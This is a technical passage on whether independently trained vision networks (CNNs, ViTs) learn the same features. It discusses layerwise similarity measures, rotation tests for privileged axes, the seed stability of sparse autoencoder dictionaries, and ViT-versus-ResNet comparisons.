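The comparisons so far used images like those in the training set. Kapoor and colleagues also tested their ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy photographs and pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. The early layers of two copies agreed about as well on these as on ordinary photographs, but the deeper layers agreed less well on the altered images.

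Across the 17 sets, copies were more similar on the images they classified more accurately. This relationship was minimal in the early layers and grew stronger with depth. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that early layers represent edges and textures, which survive most alterations, whereas deep layers represent task-specific features, which do not.

The result also reveals a weakness in the evidence from ordinary photographs. As Olah and colleagues warned, many photographs activate both fur detectors and dog-body detectors. A silhouette separates the two because it has the dog's outline without the fur. Some of the agreement in deep layers may therefore come from different features that occur together in photographs. Alternatively, the copies may share their features but respond erratically to images unlike their training data. Researchers would have to examine individual features to distinguish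 these explanations, because an average similarity score is consistent with both.

### Explanations of the decline

#### Artefacts of measurement

Kapoor and colleagues compared only the centre values of the filters' outputs. This would understate the similarity of two copies that detect the same feature at slightly different positions, perhaps more so in deep layers. When they repeated the analysis with a randomly chosen position, they found practically the same trends. The trends therefore don't depend on using the centre, but the repeated analysis still compared single positions, so it doesn't fully rule out an effect from shifts. They also cite earlier work in which the best spatial shift between convolutional layers was usually close to zero.

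Other studies make the objection less worrying. Li and colleagues correlated units over all positions, Mehrer and colleagues compared the activation patterns of whole layers, and both found that similarity falls with depth. Mehrer and colleagues found this whether they used correlation, angular or Euclidean distance between images. Kapoor and colleagues got nearly identical results when they replaced the usual correlation with a rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme activations.

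The way similarity is measured can still affect the size of the decline. Cui and colleagues showed that similarity between input images inflates CKA in early layers, and the untrained baseline suggests that Procrustes has a similar problem. But an artefact seems unlikely to produce the decline by itself, because it would have to affect all these measures in the same way.

#### Task-specific features

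Early layers may compute features useful for almost any visual task, while later layers specialise. The comparison of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks fits this idea, and a more recent study tested it on tasks that differ much more.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a 3D graphics engine to create up to 100 million images for *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*. Each image showed an object from one of 117 categories at a random position and angle against a random background. They trained ResNets on the same images to estimate different things: the object's distance, its position in the image, its rotation, its category or its exact identity. A network trained on distance predicts a single number and is not trained to recognize the object.

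Even so, CKA between the distance and category networks stayed high until the last few layers. In the early and middle layers, networks trained on different objectives often differed no more than networks trained on the same objective from different seeds. They diverged in the last group of layers, and the networks trained on rotation diverged most.

Xie and colleagues found part of the reason in the training images. They trained networks to estimate distance, position or rotation, using images of either one category or many. Networks trained on many categories represented category better in their middle layers, although they never had to report it. So variation in the images can make a network learn about properties that its task does not require. Near the output, however, networks trained to identify category became less sensitive to position when position varied more.

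This supports partial universality, because features in early and middle layers seem to depend little on the objective. However, the evidence relies on CKA, and Xie and colleagues suspect that current measures miss subtle differences between such networks.

Specialisation also can't fully explain why copies diverge, since two copies with the same task should specialise in the same way. The task must leave some freedom in how a network solves it. Mehrer and colleagues found much of this freedom in how images are arranged within each class. In the final layer of All-CNN-C, consistency was 0.44 for individual images but 0.88 for the ten class centres, the average activations for each class. Averaging alone doesn't explain the difference, because the centres of randomly chosen groups of images were less consistent than the class centres.

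The copies agreed fairly well on how classes relate to one another, but much less on which dogs resemble each other. Training a classifier does little to constrain the similarities among dogs, because the network only needs to put every dog on the right side of the boundary. The layers that separated the classes best were also the least consistent between copies.

#### Accumulated random variation

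Different initial weights give each copy a slightly different first layer. The second layer then learns from different inputs and adds its own differences, as does each later layer. This would produce a gradual decline in similarity, which is roughly what Mehrer and colleagues observed. The first layers were nearly identical across copies, but a later layer could resemble its neighbours in the same network more than the corresponding layer in another copy.

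This explanation also fits the effect of width. If each unit's feature depends partly on chance, two wide layers have more opportunities to learn the same features than two narrow ones. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) confirms on synthetic data that wider networks have more similar representations, and finds that this similarity varies less between pairs of networks.

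Similarity between independently trained copies sometimes recovers in later layers, which wouldn't happen if random differences simply accumulated with depth. The most plausible explanation is that these differences build up in whatever the training objective leaves open, such as the arrangement of images within a class, while the objective limits them elsewhere.

An experiment with dropout supports this. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. When Mehrer and colleagues switched off 60% of units at a time, consistency in the final layer of All-CNN-C rose from 44% to 65%, and the images clustered more tightly around the class centres. At 80%, the centres became less consistent and overall agreement fell again. Some of the divergence between copies therefore depends on the training method, but dropout didn't eliminate the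 divergence. Without dropout, changing only the initial weights had about as much effect as training the copies on separate images of the same classes.

This explanation is less complete for self-supervised networks. MoCo networks have no class labels to cluster around, but the similarity between independently trained copies also falls with depth. Their training objective presumably doesn't determine other aspects of the representation, though Kapoor and colleagues didn't test which.

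### Why similarity can rise again near the output

Mehrer and colleagues also trained ten copies of AlexNet on ImageNet. According to *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, consistency was above 0.95 in the third layer. It fell to 62% in the first fully connected layer and rose to 84% in the penultimate layer.

Shared labels can explain this rise. Let x and y be the penultimate activations of two copies for the same image, and let W and V be the weights that turn them into class scores. If both copies give similar scores, then

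Wx ≈ Vy

for most images. With ten classes, W has ten rows, so the equation constrains at most ten directions in each layer. If the layer has 64 units, the remaining 54 directions have no effect on the scores and can differ freely. This is close to what Kornblith and colleagues found in a CIFAR-10 network, where two copies shared about ten dimensions of a 64-unit penultimate layer.

Wang and colleagues had already given this explanation for the high similarity they sometimes saw near the output. Consistent with it, the similarity was absent in VGG16 networks with relatively low accuracy on ImageNet, and between a trained and an untrained network. High similarity in the penultimate layer is weak evidence for universal features, because two accurate networks have to agree there to some extent even if they compute their answers differently.

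Labels probably don't explain every recovery. Li and colleagues found a recovery in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, but in Mehrer and colleagues' version of the network, the next layer was the least consistent. The studies used different measures, so which layer appears least consistent may depend on whether one compares units or distances between images.

Labels do not always restore consistency between networks. In All-CNN-C, consistency was lowest in the ninth and last convolutional layer, even though that layer has only ten filters, the same as the number of classes. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* describes an even clearer case, in which the final representation of CIFAR-10 images in ResNet18 networks was limited to two dimensions. Images of each class formed a cluster, and some pairs of clusters, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours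 in every training run. But the arrangement of other clusters varied between runs, so networks with similar accuracy had very dissimilar representations.

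## Whether the same neurons or directions recur

Permutation scores of 0.2 to 0.3, like those of the worst-matched deep layers, are hard to interpret on their own. Part of the score may come from units that recur in both copies. But when a unit is compared with hundreds of candidates, at least one will usually correlate with it slightly by chance. If a few strong patterns dominate a layer, almost any mixture of its units will also correlate with almost any other. Researchers therefore compare the score with the one the layer would get if its axes were arbitrary.

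### The rotation test

Let X₁ and X₂ be the activations of the same layer in two copies of a network, for the same images. The test has four steps:

1. Find the best one-to-one pairing of the units and record the permutation score s(X₁, X₂).
2. Draw a random rotation Q and compute X₁Q. Each column is now a mixture of all the original units.
3. Find the best pairing again from scratch and record s(X₁Q, X₂).
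4. Compare the two scores.

Rotating a network's activations doesn't change its Procrustes or CKA scores, but it may change its permutation score. If the copies' features lie along arbitrary directions, the original axes are no better than random ones, and the permutation score should hardly change after rotation. If the score falls, the copies share a preferred set of axes, called privileged axes. This sensitivity to rotation is why network B, with its mixed curve and fur units, scored only 0.71 against network A.

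Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to every convolutional layer of their CNNs. The table gives the lowest and highest scores of any layer in the ImageNet networks.

| Network | Original axes | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 |
| ResNet50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 |
| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 |

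Rotation lowered the score in every layer of these four networks, except in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100, where the score rose by about 3% in at least one layer. Rotation also lowered the average score of the self-supervised MoCo networks by about 15%, so shared axes don't depend on class labels.

Kapoor and colleagues describe some of the drops in score after rotation as larger than 200%, which is impossible for a positive score. Their percentages fit how much higher the original score is than the rotated one. For VGG19 the original is 42% to 90% higher, so rotation removed 30% to 47% of the score. The remaining score doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so it isn't evidence that individual units recur. CNNs do share axes, but less completely than the raw permutation scores suggest.

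In ViT-B/16, rotation made no detectable difference in any layer, whether the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that CNNs converge on shared axes, while the axes ViTs use vary from run to run.

The evidence about ViTs is much more limited, though, because it again comes only from the class token of networks trained for 25 epochs. Local features such as curves are presumably represented in the patch tokens, which may behave differently.

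A study of language models shows how such a test could miss a small effect. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared one small model with others, mostly transformers, on 627 sentences. They matched units on some of the sentences and scored the matches on the rest. The average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the original axes scored higher in all 12 pairs. The best rotation found scored far higher than the original axes, so most of the shared structure did not lie along those axes. In a separate comparison across training, the gap between the original and randomly rotated axes was close to zero at the start and grew most towards the end. If ViTs resemble language models in this respect, 25 epochs may have been too few for the gap to show.

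### Why CNNs and ViTs might differ

CNNs such as ResNet and VGG apply the nonlinear function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to each unit separately. This ties the computation to particular axes. For example, if two units have the values (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the two values are first replaced by their sum and difference, each divided by √2, they become (0, 1.41). ReLU leaves these unchanged, so undoing the mixture gives the next layer (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A CNN therefore generally can't switch to rotated axes and still compute the same function; it can only reorder or rescale its units.

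*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes this as an incentive for features to line up with units, but adds that they often don't. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides experimental evidence for the incentive. It used new activation functions that favour directions other than the individual units, and after training, the activations clustered only around those directions.

Two copies of a network can both have an incentive to use the axes and still put different features on them. *Contravariance Theory* proves that privileged axes can follow from the constraints of the task, which is a reason the features might match. According to de Varda and colleagues, the result applies to units with their own nonlinearity.

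The residual stream of a ViT has no elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU. Each layer reads from the stream through a weight matrix and adds its output back. Rotating everything that enters the stream, and reversing the rotation wherever a layer reads from it, therefore leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. Two copies of the network could then represent the same features in entirely different coordinates. A standard ResNet also adds each block's output to a running total, but it then applies ReLU to each unit of that total separately, so a rotation would generally change the function.

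However, the small two-layer network (the MLP) inside each ViT block does contain neurons with their own nonlinearity. Kapoor and colleagues didn't test these neurons, so their result doesn't rule out shared neurons elsewhere in a ViT.

Training can also favour some axes of the residual stream even though the architecture doesn't. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why the coordinates of language models matter when theory implies that they shouldn't. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual training method for transformers, which scales each weight's update separately. They confidently ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then trained a small language model with plain gradient descent and found no privileged axes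 in its stream. The weak agreement in language models may have the same cause. de Varda and colleagues suggest that some coordinates of the stream receive most of their input from a few MLP neurons and inherit what those neurons respond to, but they haven't tested this.

### Finding directions with sparse autoencoders

If the coordinates of a ViT's stream have little meaning, researchers have to look for features as directions. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the method that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used to extract interpretable features from a one-layer language model. For an activation vector h, an SAE computes

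z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The function σ makes the entries of z non-negative, and most of them zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z gives its strength for the current input. Together, the columns form the dictionary, which usually holds several times as many directions as h has dimensions. In the original version, training minimises

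‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages the SAE from using many directions at once, and α sets the balance between the two. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

An SAE uses sparsity to select among directions. Any set of independent directions that spans the space could reconstruct h perfectly, but only some sets can do so using only a few directions at a time.

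Two networks can have identical features even if their SAE dictionaries point in unrelated directions. If the first network's stream is h and the second's is Rh for some rotation R, then the dictionary RW_dec reconstructs the second stream as well as W_dec reconstructs the first, using the same z. To compare the dictionaries, researchers have to align the two spaces first or check whether the entries of z respond to the same images.

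### Different dictionaries from one network

Even SAEs trained on the same network learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with a dictionary of 32,768 directions, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The researchers paired the features one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a pair as shared if both methods produced it and its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of features were shared. This fell to 30% for a larger SAE trained on Llama 3 8B.

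Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its automatically written description predicted its activity well. A single SAE therefore probably misses many features that another would find.

By contrast, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had described its SAE training as robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and a different type of SAE. In their own tests, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

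SAEs trained on vision models also learn different dictionaries when the random seed changes. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv2, a ViT that learned from images without labels. They matched the features of two dictionaries one-to-one, as closely as possible, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. Identical dictionaries would score 1. TopK SAEs scored 0.54 and SAEs with an L1 penalty scored 0.71. Fel and colleagues take a score of about 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts survive a change of seed. But the average can't establish that, because it could be the same if every feature had a moderately similar partner.

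Close directions don't guarantee that two features do the same job, either. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from a layer, separately removed its match from another SAE, and compared how the output of the vision model changed. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the error over a set of images is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. In the sixth layer of DINOv2, 12% of matched pairs passed, compared with 41% in the eleventh layer of SigLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and 70% in the eleventh layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. About two in five of the sixth-layer pairs failed even when their encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7. Better SAEs might agree more often, since these were trained on just 4,000 images and those in the sixth layer were not very sparse, using an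 average of 552 features per token.

### Unstable features and shared subspaces

Some of the differences between SAEs may come from dividing the same region of activation space in different ways. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a language model. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Yet the main directions spanned by the unstable features in one run also accounted well for those in other runs.

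A synthetic experiment shows how this can happen. It used data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. A learned feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe points in a plane. Two SAEs can therefore find the same plane but have no features in common within it.

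In GPT-2, though, the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Agreement on such a large region is much less informative than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

Li tried to use a weighted sum of all the features in one SAE to reproduce the effect of removing a poorly matched feature from the other. This worked for at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of poorly matched pairs in each setting. Two SAEs may span the same region but be unable to reproduce each other's features, because their features are active on different tokens.

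Instability also matters less if the unstable features have little effect on the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features from the reconstruction damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. A comparison of two dictionaries that counts every feature equally will therefore exaggerate how much they differ in the features the network uses.

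### Why the usual scores do not settle which dictionary is right

Common tests may not show which of two dictionaries works better. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these tests can barely distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. The team trained the partly random SAEs on language models while fixing the dictionary or the encoder at random values, or while keeping each dictionary direction close to its random starting value.

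| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If an SAE can score this well with directions close to a random starting point, different starting points can lead to different dictionaries that score about equally well. Korznikov and colleagues also made synthetic data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43% but also missed most of the rare features.

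Agreement between seeds appears to be a more useful check than interpretability scores. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has no learned features. Many of the autoencoders' features still received high interpretability scores, but the share that recurred across seeds fell sharply.

### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

Fel and colleagues' solution, the archetypal SAE, requires each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations:

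D = WC

Each dictionary direction (a row of D) is a weighted average of 32,000 representative activations (the rows of C), which are found by clustering the data. The weights in each row of W are non-negative and sum to 1. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages. On DINOv2, it raised the average cosine similarity between runs from 0.54 to 0.93, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

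Most of this gain may come from the starting point. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, noticed that every archetypal run began with the same dictionary, taken from the same clusters. They repeated the comparison on DINOv2 with pictures of rabbits. The average cosine was 0.57 for ordinary SAEs with random starts, 0.76 for archetypal SAEs, and 0.93 for ordinary SAEs that started from the same clusters. In a language model, archetypal SAEs with different random starts converged more slowly than ordinary ones. The tests were small, with one class of images and no search over training settings, but they show that a shared starting point can be enough to make two dictionaries agree.

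Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, changed how the method finds z. An ordinary encoder estimates z in a single step, and errors in that estimate then affect how the dictionary learns. Their method, ConSDL, instead solves a small optimisation problem for each input:

z = the non-negative vector that minimises ½‖h − W_dec z − b_dec‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

ConSDL then re-estimates the non-zero entries without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and discourages near-duplicate directions from being active together. In synthetic data, ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly, and across methods, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary. This supports using agreement as a guide to recovery, at least for data that are sparse sums of directions.

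Across two vision transformers and two language models, ConSDL's dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between seeds. This was only 1.9% better than the best existing method, but the agreement of z improved by 13.3%. On CLIP, a ViT trained on images with captions, about 9,000 of some 12,000 features recurred, compared with 4,000 for an ordinary SAE. ConSDL takes more compute to train, and Choi and colleagues didn't test it on models with billions of parameters.

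Another option is to train many SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from such features. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as before. This method gives a more reproducible dictionary but requires training several SAEs first.

### What a mismatch between dictionaries can show

A mismatch between two networks' features is evidence against universality only to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement between SAEs trained on the same network, with the same method, dictionary size and amount of data. Suppose that 40% of the features in one ViT's dictionary have a counterpart in another's. If two SAEs trained on the first ViT share only 45% of their features, at most a small part of the mismatch could be due to the networks. If they shared 90%, the same 40% would be much stronger evidence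 against universality.

Even an excess mismatch could arise because the researcher aligned the two spaces poorly, or because one network's activations are harder to describe with an SAE. Training one SAE jointly on several models removes the need to match separate dictionaries, but its features may then depend on how much weight each model gets in training.

A matched SAE feature is usually more informative than an unmatched one, provided the SAEs were initialized independently. None of Li's pairs passed when he matched trained features to SAEs with random directions, or when he shuffled the matches. An unmatched feature may be absent from the second network, divided differently by its SAE, or present but not found. For now, the lower regression and Procrustes scores of deep layers are better evidence that networks differ than unmatched SAE features are, because those measures don't require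 deciding first what the features are.

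## How vision transformers process images differently from convolutional networks

A vision transformer (ViT) can combine information from across the whole image in its first layer, while the first filters of a convolutional network (CNN) cover only a few pixels. Their early layers are therefore less alike than those of two networks that differ only in their random seed, which are nearly identical. ViTs and CNNs still learn many of the same kinds of feature, in roughly the same order.

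### How the layers line up

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared four ViTs of different sizes with two ResNets, and much of the later work builds on its results. Most of the networks were trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million labelled images. The researchers computed CKA between every pair of layers, first within each network and then between networks. They counted intermediate steps such as normalisation as layers, so ResNet50 has well over 50 layers by their count.

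The layers of a ResNet fell into distinct stages, with little similarity between the lower and higher layers. In a ViT, similarity between layers was much more uniform, and even the lowest and highest layers resembled each other.

The lower half of a ResNet matched roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT. For example, the lowest 100 layers of ResNet152 were most similar to the lowest 30 layers of ViT-H/14. The upper half of the ResNet matched about the next third of the ViT. The final third of the ViT matched no part of the ResNet well, probably because those layers mainly update the class token, which ResNets don't have.

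The two architectures seem to pass through partly similar representations in the same order, but the ViT reaches them in fewer layers. Kapoor and colleagues usually found the best match at a similar depth, a rule that may need adjusting when the architectures differ this much. Some of the early match may come from the images themselves, since Cui and colleagues showed that similar inputs inflate CKA in early layers. Raghu and colleagues report no baseline from two ViTs trained with different seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch in the last third is due to architecture.

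### Attention in the early layers

Each self-attention layer contains several heads, and each head has its own way of deciding how much every patch should draw on every other. To see how far the heads look, Raghu and colleagues calculated

distance of a head = average over patches i of Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · (pixels between patches i and j)

where aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that patch i gives to patch j. They averaged this over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers of the ViTs trained on JFT-300M, some heads attended to nearby patches and others to the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads attended globally.

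To test whether access to the whole image changes the features a ViT learns, Raghu and colleagues sorted the attention heads in its first block by attention distance and compared subsets of them with the lower layers of a ResNet. CKA similarity was highest for the most local heads and fell steadily as attention distance increased. The global heads therefore compute features that the early layers of a ResNet do not.

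The two architectures therefore diverge even in their early layers. Universality is defensible for the early layers of two copies of a CNN, but part of a ViT's first block already lacks a close counterpart in a CNN's early layers. The test used only the ResNet's lower layers, so it doesn't show whether a ResNet develops the missing features later. It also selected among existing heads without changing the network, so local heads might resemble a ResNet because of some other property that accompanies locality.

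Something other than attention may explain the difference. In a preliminary comparison, Raghu and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer, a network that mixes information across the whole image without attention, behaved more like a ViT than like a ResNet. The cause may be early global mixing of any kind, or something else that ViT and MLP-Mixer share, such as cutting the image into patches.

### Local attention depends on the training data

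A CNN's filters are local by design, but a ViT has to learn to attend locally. Raghu and colleagues found that the two largest ViTs they tested, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, did not learn this in their lower layers when trained only on ImageNet, and were much less accurate than when trained with JFT-300M. The smaller ViT-B/32 learned to attend locally from ImageNet alone and performed about as well as it did with JFT-300M.

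Successful ViTs partly learn the local processing that is built into CNNs, although their architecture does not require it. This is some of the better evidence for partial universality, but it is a correlation. Local attention may make a ViT accurate, or local attention and accuracy may both result from having enough training data for the size of the model.

The amount of training data affects a ViT's higher layers more than its lower ones. Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs on subsets of JFT-300M and compared each with a model trained on the full dataset. With 3% of the images, the lower layers were already very similar to those of the model trained on all of them. The higher layers needed much more data to become similar, particularly in the larger ViT. Two ViTs can therefore diverge with depth because they were trained on different amounts of data, even if their architecture and seed are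 the same.

The match between ViTs and ResNets may depend on large datasets. In *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets*, Zhu, Chen and Yang (2023) trained a small ViT and a ResNet18 from scratch on three datasets of small images. The pattern of matching layers that Raghu and colleagues had found was gone on CIFAR-10, where the ViT reached 81% accuracy and the ResNet 93%, and on CIFAR-100. Much of the pattern remained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers on which both networks reached about 95%, although the ViT now needed more of its layers to match the ResNet.

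Zhu and colleagues suggest that SVHN is simple enough for a ViT to learn local attention. By their count, it also has 600,000 images, ten times as many as either CIFAR set, so the amount of data could equally explain the result. Their study was small, and they judged the patterns by eye. Still, it suggests that a ViT that has learned poorly may not share even its lower representations with CNNs.

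### Skip connections

The similarity between a ViT's own layers has a different cause, its skip connections. Each attention layer and each MLP adds its output, f(z), to the running vector z, which a skip connection carries forward unchanged. ResNets also have skip connections, but Raghu and colleagues found that ViTs rely on them more. The ratio ‖z‖/‖f(z)‖, which is large when a layer changes its input only slightly, was much higher in the ViT than in the ResNet throughout the network.

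The ratio also showed that, until about halfway through the ViT, the layers mainly changed the patch tokens and left the class token almost unchanged. After that, they changed the class token a lot and the patch tokens only a little.

To test whether skip connections cause the uniformity, the researchers trained new ViTs without skip connections in one block. The layers before that block had very little similarity to the layers after it, although the layers within each group remained similar to one another. Removing the connections from a middle block reduced performance by 4%. This experiment is stronger evidence about cause than the comparison of attention heads, because the researchers changed one part of the design and retrained the network.

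A ViT's late layers may therefore resemble its early layers mostly because they still contain the early layers' output. CKA can easily miss new features because it gives the most weight to the largest components. If a layer adds a vector one fifth as long as its input and at right angles to it, the squared length grows by only 4%. The CKA score would barely change, even though that vector could contain everything the layer computed.

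### A finer measure reverses the result

Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, looked at how layers respond to tiny changes in a single image. They used 19 such changes, including small shifts in brightness or hue and slight rotations. If f_j(t, x) is image x after change j at strength t, and F is the network up to some layer, the response of that layer is

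u_j = the rate of change of F(f_j(t, x)) with t, at the point where the image is unaltered

This gives 19 vectors per layer, one for each kind of change. Kvinge and colleagues call this set a neural frame. Frame CKA applies ordinary CKA to the frames of two layers instead of to their activations for many images. It is high if the changes relate to one another in the same way in both layers, for instance if the responses to a brightness shift and a contrast shift point in similar directions within each layer.

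On this measure, the layers of a ViT differed from one another more than those of a ResNet50 did, the opposite of what Raghu and colleagues had found with ordinary CKA. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that the result may depend on the scale at which representations are compared. Their evidence is a pair of heatmaps for one network of each type, without summary statistics.

A second measurement points the same way. The stable rank of a frame is

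r = Σ σᵢ² / σ₁²

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of response vectors and σ₁ is the largest. It is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer responds to the changes. Stable rank fluctuated more from layer to layer in two kinds of transformer than in four CNNs, averaged over 40 images. The researchers suggest that attention, which is nonlinear even on its own, may stretch and compress the space around an image more than convolution does, but they didn't test this.

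The two results are compatible. A layer can keep images of dogs far from images of cars, as the previous layer did, while being much more or less sensitive to brightness. Ordinary CKA would then be high and frame CKA low. The uniformity of ViTs is best understood as similarity in how their layers broadly arrange images, which doesn't imply that the layers all do the same thing.

### Whether patches keep their place

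Skip connections may also explain why the patch tokens of a ViT stay tied to their positions even though every patch can influence every other. Raghu and colleagues compared tokens in the final block with patches of the input image. Interior tokens were most similar to the patch at their own position, while tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. In a ResNet, the link between a position in the final layer and the same place in the image was much weaker.

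Much of this difference came from how the networks classify. A ResNet averages over all positions before it classifies, whereas a standard ViT classifies from the class token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT that averaged its patch tokens instead, the tokens were much less closely tied to their positions. An apparent effect of attention versus convolution can therefore depend largely on the last step of the network.

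Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, dispute the claim that localisation lasts through the last layer. They agree that individual units preserve spatial information in most layers. For example, a fifth-layer unit that responded to gravel was active on almost every patch of a gravel road but not on the lizard in the middle. In the last layer, however, units tended to respond evenly across the image. A unit for shopping carts was active nearly everywhere, not only on the cart.

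Ghiasi and colleagues ran two experiments on ViT-B/16, which classified 84.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. When they kept the class token separate from the patch tokens until the last layer, accuracy fell only to 78.6%. They also applied the classification head, which normally takes the class token as input, to single patch tokens without retraining it, and it was correct 75.8% of the time on average. After the last layer, nearly every patch token evidently holds the class of the whole image, so they describe that layer as a learned version of the averaging step in a CNN.

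Raghu and colleagues had found that classifiers trained on single patch tokens did poorly in a standard ViT. The results may differ because the two studies used different ViTs and because Raghu and colleagues trained their classifiers on only ten images per class. A token could also hold information about both its own patch and the whole image. Its similarity to the image may then peak at its own patch even if most of its content concerns the whole image.

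### Separating architecture from training objective

*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compares four large models that differ in architecture and training. ViT-L, a transformer, and ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, are classifiers. DINOv2 and iGPT are transformers trained without class labels, and iGPT predicts an image pixel by pixel.

They used a measure called information imbalance. For each of N images, find its nearest neighbour in representation A, then find how that neighbour ranks among the same image's neighbours in representation B. Then

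Δ(A→B) = (2/N) · (average rank in B)

The result is close to 0 if the nearest neighbour in A is also nearest in B, and about 1 if that neighbour's rank in B is random. With the 10,000 images that Mahaut and Baroni used, a value of 0.2 means that A's nearest neighbour ranks about 1,000th in B on average. The measure is asymmetric, so it can show that A predicts B better than B predicts A.

Layers at similar relative depths generally predicted each other best, even between models. This agrees with the common order that Raghu and colleagues found, though not with their exact alignment. iGPT was the exception. Its layers all resembled one another, with imbalances of at most 0.15, and were most similar to the early layers of the other models.

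#### The irregular steps of ConvNeXt

Representations changed smoothly from layer to layer in the transformers but in jumps in ConvNeXt. For example, ConvNeXt's imbalance relative to a middle layer was around 0.2 at layer 5, rose to 0.3 at layer 6, and fell below 0.2 at the next layer. Using more images didn't smooth the curve.

Mahaut and Baroni suggest that neighbouring ConvNeXt layers specialise in different classes. They trained simple classifiers to detect one class at a time from each layer. For one class in ConvNeXt, accuracy reached 100% in an early layer, dropped to 50% for a few layers, and then kept jumping back up. They tested on a tenth of ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 images per class, so some of this variation must be noise. But the same test gave much smoother curves for ViT and iGPT.

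Convolution alone doesn't explain the jumps. ConvNeXt models trained on other objectives, one similar to DINOv2's and the other filling in hidden parts of an image, changed more smoothly than the ConvNeXt classifiers, though less smoothly than the transformers. Size also mattered, with smaller ConvNeXt classifiers showing even larger jumps. Architecture seems to have some effect on smoothness, but the training objective or training data also affects it.

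#### What classifiers lose

The training objective has a clearer effect on which properties organise the late layers. Mahaut and Baroni measured three low-level image properties (edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness) and grouped images by high, medium or low values of each. They then counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one of its groups. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% did, compared with 15.2% expected for random neighbours.

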